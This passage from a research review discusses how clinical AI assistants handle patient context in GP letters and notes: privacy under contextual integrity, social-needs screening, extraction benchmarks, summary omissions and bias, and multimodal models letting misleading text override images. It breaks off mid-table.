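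Keeping the two runs apart would also prevent a form of double counting that Dror describes in courts. If a DNA analyst's conclusion already reflects an eyewitness's account, the jury counts that account twice when it hears from both people. Similarly, the GP's word "anxious" might lower the assistant's estimate of the risk and then the estimate of the physician who reads the letter. Experiments on models have to establish whether such wording sways them.

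### Keeping information within the setting where the patient gave it

The privacy argument draws on a theory by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, who calls it contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Under this definition, a patient who tells her doctor about a rash loses no privacy, because patients are supposed to tell doctors such things. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of the social setting, such as health care, education or the family. (Nissenbaum calls these settings "contexts", which is a different use of the word from patient context.)

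Judging a flow of information requires specifying five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Her article does not discuss referral letters, but the parameters apply to what the woman with the lung nodule told her GP.

| Parameter | She tells her GP | The GP writes to the chest clinic | An assistant displays it to hospital staff |
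|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Herself, her brother and her husband | The same people | The same people |
| Sender | The patient | The GP | The assistant, from the stored letter |
| Recipient | Her own doctor | The specialist who will assess the nodule | Possibly anyone who opens her record |
| Information type | Her fear, her brother's death, her husband's dementia | The same, plus the GP's opinion of her character | The same, plus anything the assistant infers |
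| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her care | To inform a decision about the nodule | Whatever access the hospital's system allows |

The wording in the last two columns may be identical, but the readers and the conditions differ. Nissenbaum makes the same point about court records. Paper records in a courthouse were already public, but putting them online changed who could easily read them. The woman's husband is also one of the subjects in the table, although he may have told the GP nothing himself.

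Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that cover a piece of information also cover what a system infers from it. The woman might expect her GP to pass on that she is frightened and not sleeping, but she has less reason to expect a hospital screen to display "possible anxiety disorder". In Nissenbaum's view, a general consent form signed at registration would not settle this, because notice and consent are not enough to make an information flow appropriate.

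Zoe Bouchelle, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, warns in *Ethical Approaches Needed for Social Needs Screening* of unintended consequences as clinics record more of their patients' social needs and electronic record sharing expands.

The best reply is that the GP wrote the letter so that the next clinician would know these things. The theory of contextual integrity supports this reply. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, part of a guide for social researchers, illustrates the theory with patients who would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor but would object to the records being sold to a marketing company. Showing the letter to the chest physician is an ordinary, appropriate flow of information.

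The reply covers the person the GP wrote to, but it does not obviously cover a surgeon who operates on the woman's knee three years later, or progress notes that the GP wrote mainly for the practice's own use. A doctor writing a referral letter chooses what to pass on, while an assistant that searches the whole record can pick out a sentence that nobody chose to send.

The norms of health care are open to dispute. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) uses physical condition as an example of information that is appropriate to share in a medical setting, and salary as an example of information that isn't. But the man with asthma in Weiner's study could not afford his inhaler, so his finances were the most useful thing his doctor could have learned. Nissenbaum's later work can handle such cases because she defines a setting by its purposes, which for health care include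 relieving pain and curing disease. By that standard, a patient's finances are appropriate for the doctor to know when they determine whether the patient can take the drug. Privacy law and patients' wishes may settle other cases that the theory leaves open.

### Raising only the needs that someone can meet

Three paediatricians, Garg, Boynton-Jarrett and Dworkin, made the best-known version of this argument in *Avoiding the Unintended Consequences of Screening for Social Determinants of Health* (*JAMA*, 2016), which discusses clinics that ask patients about matters such as food and housing. The health service can usually provide the next test or the treatment after a positive medical screening test, but the remedy for having nowhere to live usually lies outside the clinic. Garg and colleagues call screening without the capacity to connect patients with help "ineffective and, arguably, unethical".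 Patients may expect help and be frustrated when none comes, and they may find the doctor judgmental or callous for having asked.

Patients may also not want help with a need that a clinician detects. Garg and colleagues cite a study of 340 families in which 106 screened positive for food insecurity and 107 asked for food assistance, but only 57 did both. An assistant that referred every family with a positive screen to a food bank would have referred 49 families that had not asked for help and missed 50 that had. Garg and colleagues therefore advise against automatic referral and want clinicians to find out the family's priorities first.

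Dworkin wrote on his hospital's blog that the article urged more screening for social needs, under the principles that clinics should involve families in decisions, link screening to services, offer it to all their patients and build on families' strengths. Garg, Byhoff and Wexler report in *Implementation considerations for social determinants of health screening and referral interventions* that the US National Academy of Sciences has since endorsed screening and that payers have incentivized it in Massachusetts and Oregon. Some critics still think clinics do it badly. Healthcare Innovation's *Policy Researchers* quotes a group who warn that health systems have paid little attention to trust and to parents' dignity.

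The argument is weaker for an assistant that reads existing notes. Screening raises a patient's hopes because someone asks her the question. The woman with the nodule has already told her GP about her husband, and a line on the chest physician's screen raises no new hopes until the physician mentions it. She may even assume the hospital knows, in which case saying nothing could also seem callous. The remaining harms are that clinicians may face problems they cannot solve and that some may raise a painful subject clumsily.

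Some needs also take only minutes to address. The doctor switched the man with asthma to a cheaper generic by writing a prescription, without help from social services. Garg and colleagues themselves count giving patients information about resources as a form of referral, and mention 2-1-1, a free US helpline that connects people to services. Although the chest clinic cannot provide a permanent carer for the woman's husband, it can let her choose the day of the biopsy.

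Clinicians can often plan around a need they cannot meet. A hospital may have no housing for a man who sleeps in his car, but his doctor should still know he sleeps there before prescribing a drug that needs refrigeration. The argument for holding context back is strongest when the subject is sensitive, no help is available and the information would not change the plan.

### How the arguments combine

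The argument about bias is a reason to limit how the assistant weighs patient context, but not to hide the letter from the chest physician once the reading of the scan is on record. The arguments about privacy and unmet needs support limiting what the assistant surfaces, but not leaving the brother's death out of the risk estimate. A hospital can therefore accept any one of these arguments and reject the others, and the result for the woman with the nodule would depend on which it accepted.

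| Argument the hospital accepts | How the assistant reads the scan | What the chest physician sees | What the booking clerk sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias only | First without the letter, then with the relevant parts | The whole letter, after the first reading | The whole letter |
| Privacy only | With the letter from the start | Whatever bears on the nodule and its treatment | Only that she needs a choice of dates |
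| Unmet needs only | With the letter from the start | Her caring role, and her fear if someone can talk to her about it | Her caring role, because the clerk can offer another date |

If a hospital limits what the assistant shows physicians for privacy reasons, the assistant could still base its diagnosis on details that the physician never sees. The hospital therefore has to stop the assistant from using those details as well, at least the ones it hides.

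People who disagree about these designs may share the same values but expect different facts. The case for sequential reading would be much weaker if experiments showed that patient context makes models' diagnoses more accurate and that irrelevant wording doesn't change them. It would be stronger if a frightened tone alone could change a recommendation. The privacy argument depends on who opens these displays and whether patients object when they find out. How far unmet needs should limit surfacing depends on how often clinicians can act on the needs they see, and whether patients are better off when they do.

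Every row of the table also depends on the assistant having understood the letter, because neither reading the scan first nor restricting the display would correct a misreading.

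## Whether models find patient context in notes and report it faithfully

Researchers usually test whether a model can read patient context by having it sort statements in clinical notes into fixed categories, a task called extraction. Recent models do this well for housing, employment and substance use, at least when the passage is short and states the fact plainly. There is much less evidence on whether they detect fear or exhaustion. A model that finds a fact when asked for it may still omit it from a summary, which is how most clinicians will see its work.

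### How extraction works

Researchers first choose categories of patient context, and annotators then label a sample of notes by hand to make an answer key. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) used seven broad categories, including housing, employment and social resources, divided into 23 subcategories, such as living alone. Two annotators separately labelled 226 short passages from the records of 171 patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Boston, and then settled their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.95 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the subcategories, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

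A statement counted only if it was about the patient rather than a relative, was current and was more than a possibility.

Developers can fine-tune a model to produce these labels by training it further on hand-labelled notes. They can also prompt it, which leaves the model unchanged and puts the definitions in its instructions, often with a few worked examples. Many older systems instead relied on hand-written rules that searched for keywords.

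Researchers then compare the model's labels with the answer key. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the model found. F1 combines the two and is low if either one is low. With five examples in its prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini gave 283 correct subcategory labels and 37 false ones, and missed 39:

- Precision = 283 / (283 + 37) = 0.88
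- Recall = 283 / (283 + 39) = 0.88
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.88

A single F1 score can also hide poor performance on some categories, depending on how researchers average it. A micro-average pools all the labels, so common categories affect it most. A macro-average is the mean of the categories' separate scores, so a category with four cases counts as much as one with a hundred.

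### Scores on housing, work and money

Wang and colleagues compared seven OpenAI models with a set of keyword rules that they had refined over several rounds. These are some of their micro-averaged results for the subcategories:

| System | Correct labels | False labels | Missed labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 159 | 79 | 163 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
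| GPT-5-mini, no examples | 298 | 100 | 24 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, five examples | 272 | 37 | 50 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| o4-mini, five examples | 283 | 37 | 39 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The rules missed half the labels. They had no entry for "Section 8", a US rent subsidy, and they wrongly labelled digestive problems with eating as a lack of food. The LLMs correctly treated "patient needs WIC", which refers to a US nutrition programme for women and young children, as a sign of food insecurity. The rules caught a few things that the LLMs missed, such as a patient's involvement in a church community. A combination of the two methods scored highest for the broad categories.

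GPT-5-mini missed the fewest labels but also produced 100 false ones. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on how the assistant uses the labels. If it shows the clinician the sentence behind each label, the clinician can dismiss a false label in seconds, whereas a missed one stays hidden unless somebody reads the whole note. High recall therefore justifies some false labels when the assistant only surfaces context, but an assistant that contacts social services on its own needs high precision. Developers can adjust the balance between precision and recall through the prompt. Precision rose when Wang's team told the models to accept only explicit evidence, and recall rose when it told them to accept whatever was reasonably likely.

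These scores probably overstate how well the systems would do on ordinary notes. The team chose passages by keyword search, so the test left out any statement that contained none of the keywords. The team also selected about ten passages for each subcategory, which made rare circumstances far more common in the test than in ordinary notes. When it tried o4-mini on 500 unselected passages, it saw few false labels, but only 42 of those passages contained any relevant information, too few to show how much the model would miss.

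Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Flan-T5, an earlier open model from Google, to find social determinants of health in clinical notes. *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* reports a macro-averaged F1 of about 0.7 on single sentences. The models identified 93.8% of the patients with adverse social circumstances, while diagnosis codes identified 2.0%. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* reports a similar gap at Nantes University Hospital, where a model found at least one social determinant for 95.8% of patients, compared with 2.8% for the codes. Part of the French gap may come from including marital status and occupation, which doctors often mention in notes but have little reason to code.

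Prompting now extracts plain facts from notes almost as well as fine-tuning. In *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes*, Dogan, Yu and Peng (2026) tested o4-mini on a public collection of social history sections, the part of a hospital note that covers how a patient lives. They gave the model the annotators' guidelines and 50 examples, ran it three times on each note and kept the majority answer. It reached a micro-averaged F1 of 0.866 across living status, employment, alcohol, tobacco and drugs, compared with 0.889 for Microsoft's system, the best in a 2022 competition on the same data.

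Dogan and colleagues then checked 100 of the outputs by hand. Of the 78 errors the scoring program counted, 23 came from problems with the answer key or the scoring, such as whether to count a fiancé as family. Among the 55 real errors, the most common was recording only one event when a note contained several of the same type. This could matter a good deal when a patient's circumstances change. If a man lived with his daughter until last month and now lives alone, a model might record only that he lived with his daughter. The model also tended to rely on explicit wording. For example, it recognized "homeless" but missed "on the streets".

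### Where performance falls

The social history sections in that collection average 37 words. A real record may run to hundreds of pages, with the relevant facts in several places. Khan, Landes and colleagues (2026), in *Social Determinants of Health Prediction for ICD-9 Code with Reasoning Models*, worked with the notes from 139 whole hospital admissions and asked seven models which of eight social codes applied to each. GPT-5-mini did best, with a micro-averaged F1 of 0.89. Its macro-average was only 0.67, because it did much worse in some of the less common categories:

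| Category | Admissions with it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homelessness | 97 | 100% | 95% |
| Alcoholism in the family | 30 | 97% | 100% |
| Unemployment | 28 | 96% | 85% |
| Legal problems | 14 | 56% | 45% |
| No family caregiver | 12 | 96% | 53% |
| Emotional abuse | 4 | 100% | 25% |

Khan and colleagues attribute the low recall to scattered evidence. A single word is often enough to show that a patient is homeless, but a reader may have to combine a nurse's remark about visitors with a line in the discharge plan to tell that nobody can look after him. The model could not combine evidence across notes because the researchers had it read each note separately and pooled the labels afterwards. They also told it to be conservative and apply the caregiver code only if a patient had no family contact, no support and no one to help. A model that read the whole admission at once,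 under looser instructions, might do better. The numbers are also small, and a single person made the answer key.

Giving a model more text at once can worsen its performance. When Dogan and colleagues raised the number of examples in the prompt from 50 to 100, F1 on a small test set fell from 0.88 to 0.76. They note that models often neglect the middle of a long prompt. Newer models may do better, but a developer cannot assume that a model that reads one letter well will read twenty years of notes equally well.

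Another difficulty with rare circumstances is that a fine-tuned model has few examples to learn from. *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in US death investigation reports, where eviction or a friend's recent suicide appears in only a small share of cases. Its system needs no labelled examples of the rare event. One prompt finds sentences that may be relevant, another checks them, and a third decides whether the event happened in the two weeks before the death. In a pilot study, six people labelled reports faster and more accurately when the system highlighted the relevant sentences. They had labelled the same reports without help the day before, so practice may explain some of the gain.

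Results from new hospitals conflict. Keloth and colleagues (2025), whose results Wang, Kabir and colleagues quote, fine-tuned Llama models on notes from four institutions and obtained macro-averaged F1 scores from 0.53 to 0.84, and from 0.45 to 0.59 for finer categories. In *SBDH-Reader*, Gu, He and colleagues (2025) developed prompts for GPT-4o on intensive care records from 2001 to 2012, then tested them on 971 recent notes from a medical centre in Texas. F1 scores there ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across six categories.

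Prompting a general model may work better at new sites than fine-tuning one on local notes, since a fine-tuned model can pick up the habits of the doctors who wrote its training data. But Gu's team chose categories that doctors tend to record plainly, such as marital status and tobacco use, so comparing the two sets of scores cannot confirm this. In a systematic review of 142 studies, *Applications of Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained at one institution often do worse at others. Wang, Dogan and Khan also used hospital notes, so a GP's referral letter would be an unfamiliar kind of document as well. To know how well an assistant reads its letters, a clinic will have to test it on some of them.

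### Fear, sleeplessness and caring for a relative

None of these extraction studies reports a score for fear, grief or sleeplessness, and the high scores for housing and employment are not evidence that a model will detect that a patient is frightened. Half of the studies in Rajwal and colleagues' review looked at housing, nearly half at employment, and about a third at social isolation, the common topic closest to a patient's emotional life. The review covered only social determinants, so it would have missed research on insomnia as a symptom or on mood in psychiatric notes.

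Emotions are probably harder for models to identify, because a note can imply them without naming them. A model should easily find the fear in "She is frightened", but a GP might instead write that the woman had asked three times whether the needle could spread the cancer, which leaves the reader to infer it. Wang and colleagues found that o4-mini sometimes missed what a passage implied and sometimes inferred too much from too little evidence. People may also disagree on the right answer. Social resources, probably the least concrete of the team's seven categories, was one of the two that caused most of the annotators' disagreements. An F1 score for fear means little if annotators cannot agree on whether a note expresses it.

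The categories also fit some practical circumstances badly. Khan's list has a code for a patient who lacks a family caregiver but none for a patient who is a caregiver. In Wang's scheme, the woman with the nodule might well fall under "living with or accompanied by someone". That label would probably be true, but it sounds reassuring, whereas the GP's point is that she has nobody to leave her husband with.

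An assistant could quote a sentence such as "She cares alone for her husband, who has dementia" instead of categorizing it, and let the clinician interpret it. Quoting keeps the GP's wording and avoids misclassifying the sentence. The assistant must still choose which sentences to display, and studies of summaries show how that choice can go wrong.

### What summaries lose or change

A summary can misreport patient context in four ways. Invented summaries of the GP's letter show the differences:

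| Failure | What the summary says |
|---|---|
| Omission | "58-year-old woman with a 9 mm lung nodule, for assessment." |
| Softening | "She has some family commitments and is a little worried." |
| Invention | "Her daughter helps at home." |
| Opinion turned into fact | "She suffers from anxiety." |

A clinician who compares the summary with the letter will immediately notice the invented daughter. The omission is harder to notice because the shorter version reads as if it were complete. Softening keeps the subject but drops the detail that would change the plan, so a clinician who reads only "some family commitments" won't know to arrange a sitter. When the summary turns the GP's remark into a diagnosis, the error may even pass an automatic check against the source, because the word "anxious" appears in the letter.

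*Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence of omission and softening. Rickman started with descriptions of older people's care needs that social workers in a London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used Llama 3, Meta's open model, to make a version of each text with the person's gender swapped, and discarded any pair whose sentences did not match in length. Rickman also excluded texts that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the gender could change the situation. This produced counterfactual pairs for 617 people with an average age of 82.

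Four models then summarized both versions of every text at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, two small models from 2019 used as benchmarks. Rickman compared the tone of the men's and women's summaries and how often they mentioned health and other themes or used particular words.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of these measures. Gemma showed the largest. Its summaries used about 5% more words for physical health and 8% more for mental health when the person was a man. It described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times, although the underlying texts were the same. Some of the individual pairs differ far more than these averages:

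| Gemma on the man | Gemma on the woman |
|---|---|
| In hospital after a fall, with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | In hospital after a fall, with "subsequent health complications" |
| Referred after "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities", despite poor mobility and memory |

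The woman's version softens the illness in the first row and omits the injury in the second. In the last row, it nearly reverses the man's version. Rickman picked these pairs as illustrations, so they do not show how often such large differences occur. A difference this large could easily mislead a manager deciding which new case to visit first, though Rickman did not test whether summaries like these change the care people receive.

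Chance could explain part of the difference in any one pair, because these models give a slightly different summary each time. It is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, which ran through several measures and appeared again in about 400 synthetic case notes. Both 2024 models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and Google has since released newer versions of Gemma, so the specific results may not hold for current models. But two models of similar size and age behaved so differently on the same notes that a hospital cannot judge one product by the results of another.

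Llama 3's clean result is also limited, because comparing pairs reveals only the information that a model treats differently for men and women. If Llama 3 had left loneliness out of every summary, the men's and women's versions would still have matched.

Invention was rare by comparison. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases in which a model had named a condition that the source did not mention. The search would not have caught an invented relative or worry. In the study by Dogan and colleagues, a weaker model, a small version of Llama, sometimes reported facts from the examples in its prompt as if they came from the patient's note, an error that could attribute someone else's home circumstances to the patient.

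Rickman's results also include a judgement presented as fact. From one pair of notes about a person who insisted on managing without help, BART added a sentence to the woman's summary only: "Ms Smith continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs." Presumably a social worker had formed that view, but the summary doesn't attribute it to anyone. BART used the word "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither Rickman nor the other researchers cited here counted how often models present opinions as facts, and this gap matters because referral letters contain many opinions.

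### Emotional weight

A summary may mention an event and still misjudge how much it matters. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, using interviews in which 154 American adults described the chapters of their lives. Three small open models summarized the interviews. Three psychology researchers who knew the material then read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries.

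The researchers repeatedly commented that the models left out or glossed over serious emotional events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. Another summary mentioned the murder of the speaker's father in a matter-of-fact way. A third left out the childhood sexual abuse that a woman had talked about at length, possibly because safety training steers models away from the subject. The models also made the stories more cheerful than the speakers had, and most often named resilience, family and personal growth as themes.

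Models that make these omissions can still score well for accuracy. The best of the three models averaged 3.1 out of 4 when the researchers rated the accuracy of its summaries, where 3 meant "mostly accurate". A summary can leave out the brother's death even if every sentence in it is true. In the GP's letter, a similar omission would remove both a piece of family history and the reason for the woman's fear.

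The interviews were not clinical notes, and the prompt asked the models how each person found meaning in life, which invites an uplifting answer. The models might have kept more of the painful material if the prompt had asked for anything likely to affect treatment. Eight interviews are also too few to estimate how often this happens. The study still gives reason to doubt that a model will give a distressing event due weight unless asked to.

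### When an AI system wrote the note

Until now, people have written these notes, but that is changing. Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which draft a note from a recording of the appointment, and hospitals file AI-written summaries in the record. A scribe could preserve more patient context than a busy doctor would. If a man says that things have been tough since he lost his job, the recording contains the remark even if the doctor ignores it. But the scribe's note is itself a summary, so it too can omit or soften what the patient said. If it leaves out the remark and nobody keeps the recording, later readers can't recover it.

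Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when one model reads notes written by another. They took the records of 300 hospital admissions that predated the LLM era and had models write the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. They then altered the records in two ways and looked for changes in what the models wrote.

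One alteration was note bloat, the build-up of redundant text in a record. Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written summaries of the earlier notes until these made up as much as half of the record. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of copied human text or standard filler. The AI summaries did more harm. When they made up half the record, another LLM rated the main model's output 0.47 points less accurate on a five-point scale than with copied human text. That loss is modest, about half the difference between two runs of the same model on the same record. However, all seven models tested showed the same effect, though smaller, when their output was measured by its overlap with the doctor's own summary.

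The harm apparently came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their style. When a model reworded human notes without changing their content, the later output did not get measurably worse. The later model may have adopted the earlier one's selection of what mattered, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

The other alteration was diagnostic overcall, Liu and colleagues' term for when an AI-written note lists a possible diagnosis that the record does not support. In their example, a doctor writes that a cancer is unlikely to have returned. The doctor mentions recurrence only because the worried patient keeps asking about it, but a model takes the sentence to mean that the doctor is seriously considering it.

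To measure how often models repeat such errors, the researchers had a model rewrite a passage in each record, then made a second copy that added one unsupported condition, cautiously worded as a possibility. The main model repeated the addition in 25% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main diagnosis, and in 16% when it does not. Rates for five other models ranged from 3% to 31%. The models nearly always kept the cautious wording and almost never presented the condition as confirmed. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the difference.

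A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and thought only 14 of the additions were overcalls, so the method for choosing them was imperfect. Seven of those 14 appeared in the later summary, and the clinician judged that five of these would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The records were artificial mixtures, and one reviewer's opinion of seven cases is weak evidence of harm, but the experiment shows that a model can pass on another model's mistake in wording that looks suitably careful.

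Liu and colleagues tested only diagnoses, not emotions or social circumstances, but the same thing could happen to the GP's letter. Suppose an AI summary turned "a rather anxious lady" into "possible anxiety disorder" and left out the husband. An assistant at another clinic might repeat that label, and if it read only the summary, it would have no information about the husband. It would do better to check the original letter. The hospital can make this easier by marking AI-written notes and linking each one to its source.

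## What notes add to multimodal diagnosis, and when text overrides the image

Even when an assistant reads a letter correctly, the letter can influence its interpretation of the scan too much. A multimodal model combines several kinds of data, such as images, laboratory values and text. Notes generally make these models more accurate, though often because the notes already state much of the answer. When researchers paired a chest X-ray with text about a different patient, most models followed the text.

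### How clinical history affects radiologists

Radiologists also tend to read images better when they know something about the patient. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* reviews 20 studies. Most of the 16 that measured accuracy found that clinical information improved it. In one study, radiologists detected 52% of strokes on head CT scans when the request gave relevant information about a possible stroke, and 38% when it did not. The two groups were different patients, so those with fuller requests may have had more obvious strokes.

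The history can also lead radiologists to see things that are not there. In a small 1981 experiment with seven chest X-rays, readers found 38% of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated to them and 84% when it hinted at them. But they also reported nine abnormalities that did not exist, all suggested by the history. In another study, radiologists reported on CT scans before and after seeing the request. The request was wrong in five cases, and the report became less accurate in three of them.

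The review also contains a result that fits poorly with the advice to look at the image first. Nine readers assessed 64 children's X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.745 when they read the patient's history first, 0.693 when they read it afterwards and 0.675 without it. The difference between 0.693 and 0.675 could be due to chance. Perhaps the history helps mainly because readers then know where to look, in which case those who see the image first would have to go back to it after reading the history.

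The evidence is of moderate quality. The studies' median quality score in the review was 4 out of 9, and many of them are decades old. The benefit may depend on experience. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, two experienced radiologists gained less from clinical information than a trainee did, although one trainee's results may not apply to others.

### How a model combines images, numbers and text

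Some multimodal models process each kind of data separately and combine the results at the end. *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction* (Ruan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that predicts whether intensive care patients will die in hospital. One part of the model converts coded data, such as age, heart rate and laboratory values, into a list of numbers that captures patterns in the data, and another part does the same for the notes. Many models then join the two lists and learn to predict from the combined list.

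Ruan and colleagues instead convert each list into three amounts that add up to 1. These are the belief that the patient will die, the belief that the patient will survive, and an uncommitted remainder, which is large when the data are unclear. Dempster's rule, a formula for merging evidence, multiplies each amount from one source by each amount from the other, discards the products that contradict each other and rescales the rest. Suppose the coded data give 0.6 for death, 0.1 for survival and 0.3 uncommitted, while the notes give 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5:

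- Contradiction = (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.20
- Death = (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.60
- Survival = (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.21
- Uncommitted = (0.3 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.19

The model splits the uncommitted part evenly between the two outcomes, which gives an estimated risk of death of about 69%. The coded data alone would have given 75%, so these rather vague notes lower the estimate only a little, and a developer can see exactly by how much.

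A vision-language model usually mixes the sources much earlier. It converts small patches of the image into tokens, the units a language model processes, and puts them in the same sequence as the tokens for the words. Developers often write the laboratory values out as text too. As the model generates its answer one token at a time, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model has no separate step for weighing the scan against the letter, so the balance between them depends on what it learned in training.

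Training often favours text over images. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found models learn from many text-only tasks and from an uneven mixture of images and text. Text is also easier to use. The words "9 mm lung nodule" name the finding, but in an image the model has to pick the nodule out of mostly normal lung. If the text accompanying the training images usually gives the right answer, a model can do well without learning much from the images.

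### How much accuracy notes add

Ruan and colleagues tested their model on records from 38,469 patients at a Boston hospital, about 12% of whom died there. The AUROC in the table is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

| Data the model received | AUROC | Deaths it predicted | Predictions of death that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
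| Coded data only | 0.844 | 79% | 28% |
| Notes only | 0.727 | 68% | 20% |
| Both | 0.852 | 74% | 32% |

Adding the notes improved the AUROC by less than 0.01. The combined model raised fewer false alarms but missed more deaths, so whether it was better in practice depends on what the hospital would do with a warning.

The notes came from the first 24 hours and included nurses' notes, physicians' notes and radiology reports. The researchers cut each patient's combined text to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. They found that "recent stroke" raised the predicted risk and "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) lowered it. Clinicians wrote such phrases after examining the patient or a scan, so the model gained partly from their diagnoses.

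However, radiology reports cannot explain the whole benefit. Ruan and colleagues saw a larger improvement at a hospital in Zigong, China, where they had only nursing notes, and they thought this was probably because the notes were better and more complete. But nurses record fevers and breathing difficulties as well as visits from relatives, and the study did not measure the contribution of each kind of remark separately.

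*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarizes a 2026 study by Saab and colleagues in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 19 primary care physicians held simulated consultations with patient actors by text chat. The consultations involved skin images, heart tracings (ECGs) and clinical documents. The AI included the correct diagnosis in its top three suggestions in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for the physicians. This 12-point lead does not measure what the documents added, because it compares the AI with physicians rather than with the same AI without the documents.

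Picture quizzes do allow that comparison. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, used 945 multiple-choice cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with an image, a question and sometimes a description of the patient. OpenAI's GPT-4V Turbo answered 63% correctly with both image and text, 48% with only the text and 37% with only the image, compared with 20% for guessing. Newer models score much higher but still do much better with text. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge*, Claude 3.7 reached 89%, and adding the clinical text to the images raised the accuracy of the three models tested by 28 to 42 percentage points.

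Quiz text can give the answer away. One case in Buckley's study asked about a rash under ultraviolet light, and the model correctly named erythrasma without the image, because doctors use an ultraviolet lamp to diagnose it. The people who took the quizzes, however, did no better on cases with longer text. Buckley and colleagues compared different cases rather than the same case with and without a history, and the cases with longer text may have been harder, so this result does not contradict the radiology studies.

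*Multimodal Machine Learning Approach for Diagnosing Atopic Dermatitis*, which concerns a common form of eczema, provides an extreme example. A text-only model scored 100% on both the training and validation cases, while combining text and images gave 98.28%. Since the text alone was enough for a perfect score, it probably contained the diagnosis or something very close to it.

Text can supply diagnostic evidence that an image doesn't contain, such as how long a rash has lasted. *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Image-and-Data Assistant in Diagnosis and Management* found that an assistant that gathered a targeted history from patients was substantially more accurate than image-only systems. To judge such a gain, a hospital needs to know whether the text described the patient's symptoms or repeated another clinician's conclusion.

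### Swapping the image or the text

Buckley and colleagues also tested what happens when the text is wrong. They took the 348 cases that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone and added a fictional colleague's suggestion of a different diagnosis. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's diagnosis in 68% of cases. When they instead added an invented patient history that pointed to the wrong disease, accuracy fell to 6.8%. The model sometimes changed its answer between runs, so accuracy would have fallen somewhat even without misleading text. That variation cannot explain why the model chose the suggested disease so often.

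*On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) presents a more systematic test. It starts with an image and text from the same patient, then replaces either the image or the text with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

| Test | Image | Text | Correct answer for scoring | Score if the model follows the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | Original | Original | Original diagnosis | High |
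| Text shift | Original | From a patient with the opposite diagnosis | Original diagnosis | Low |
| Image shift | From a patient with the opposite diagnosis | Original | Original diagnosis | High |

A high score on the image shift is a bad result, because it means that the model gave the diagnosis in the text even though the new image showed the opposite.

The negative flip rate measures how often a change makes a correct answer wrong. In the 2025 study, it is the number of answers that go from correct to wrong divided by the total number of cases. If a model gets 80 of 100 cases right and a text shift makes 60 of those answers wrong, the rate is 0.60.

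Restrepo and colleagues applied the test to six open models, using 10,000 chest X-rays and 2,000 eye scans from people with and without glaucoma. Under the text shift, performance could fall far below random guessing. For Qwen-2 VL and LLaVA 1.5 on the chest X-rays, the negative flip rate was above 0.60. Replacing the images had much less effect. Med-LLaVA, which was trained on medical data, depended less on text than most but was still affected. The mismatched text also made the models' confidence a poor guide to their accuracy, and they were often confident when wrong.

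In the 2026 study, Restrepo and colleagues extended the test to eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models had to say whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays was normal or abnormal, and half were normal. These are the accuracies for four of them:

| Model | No shift | Image shift | Text shift | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
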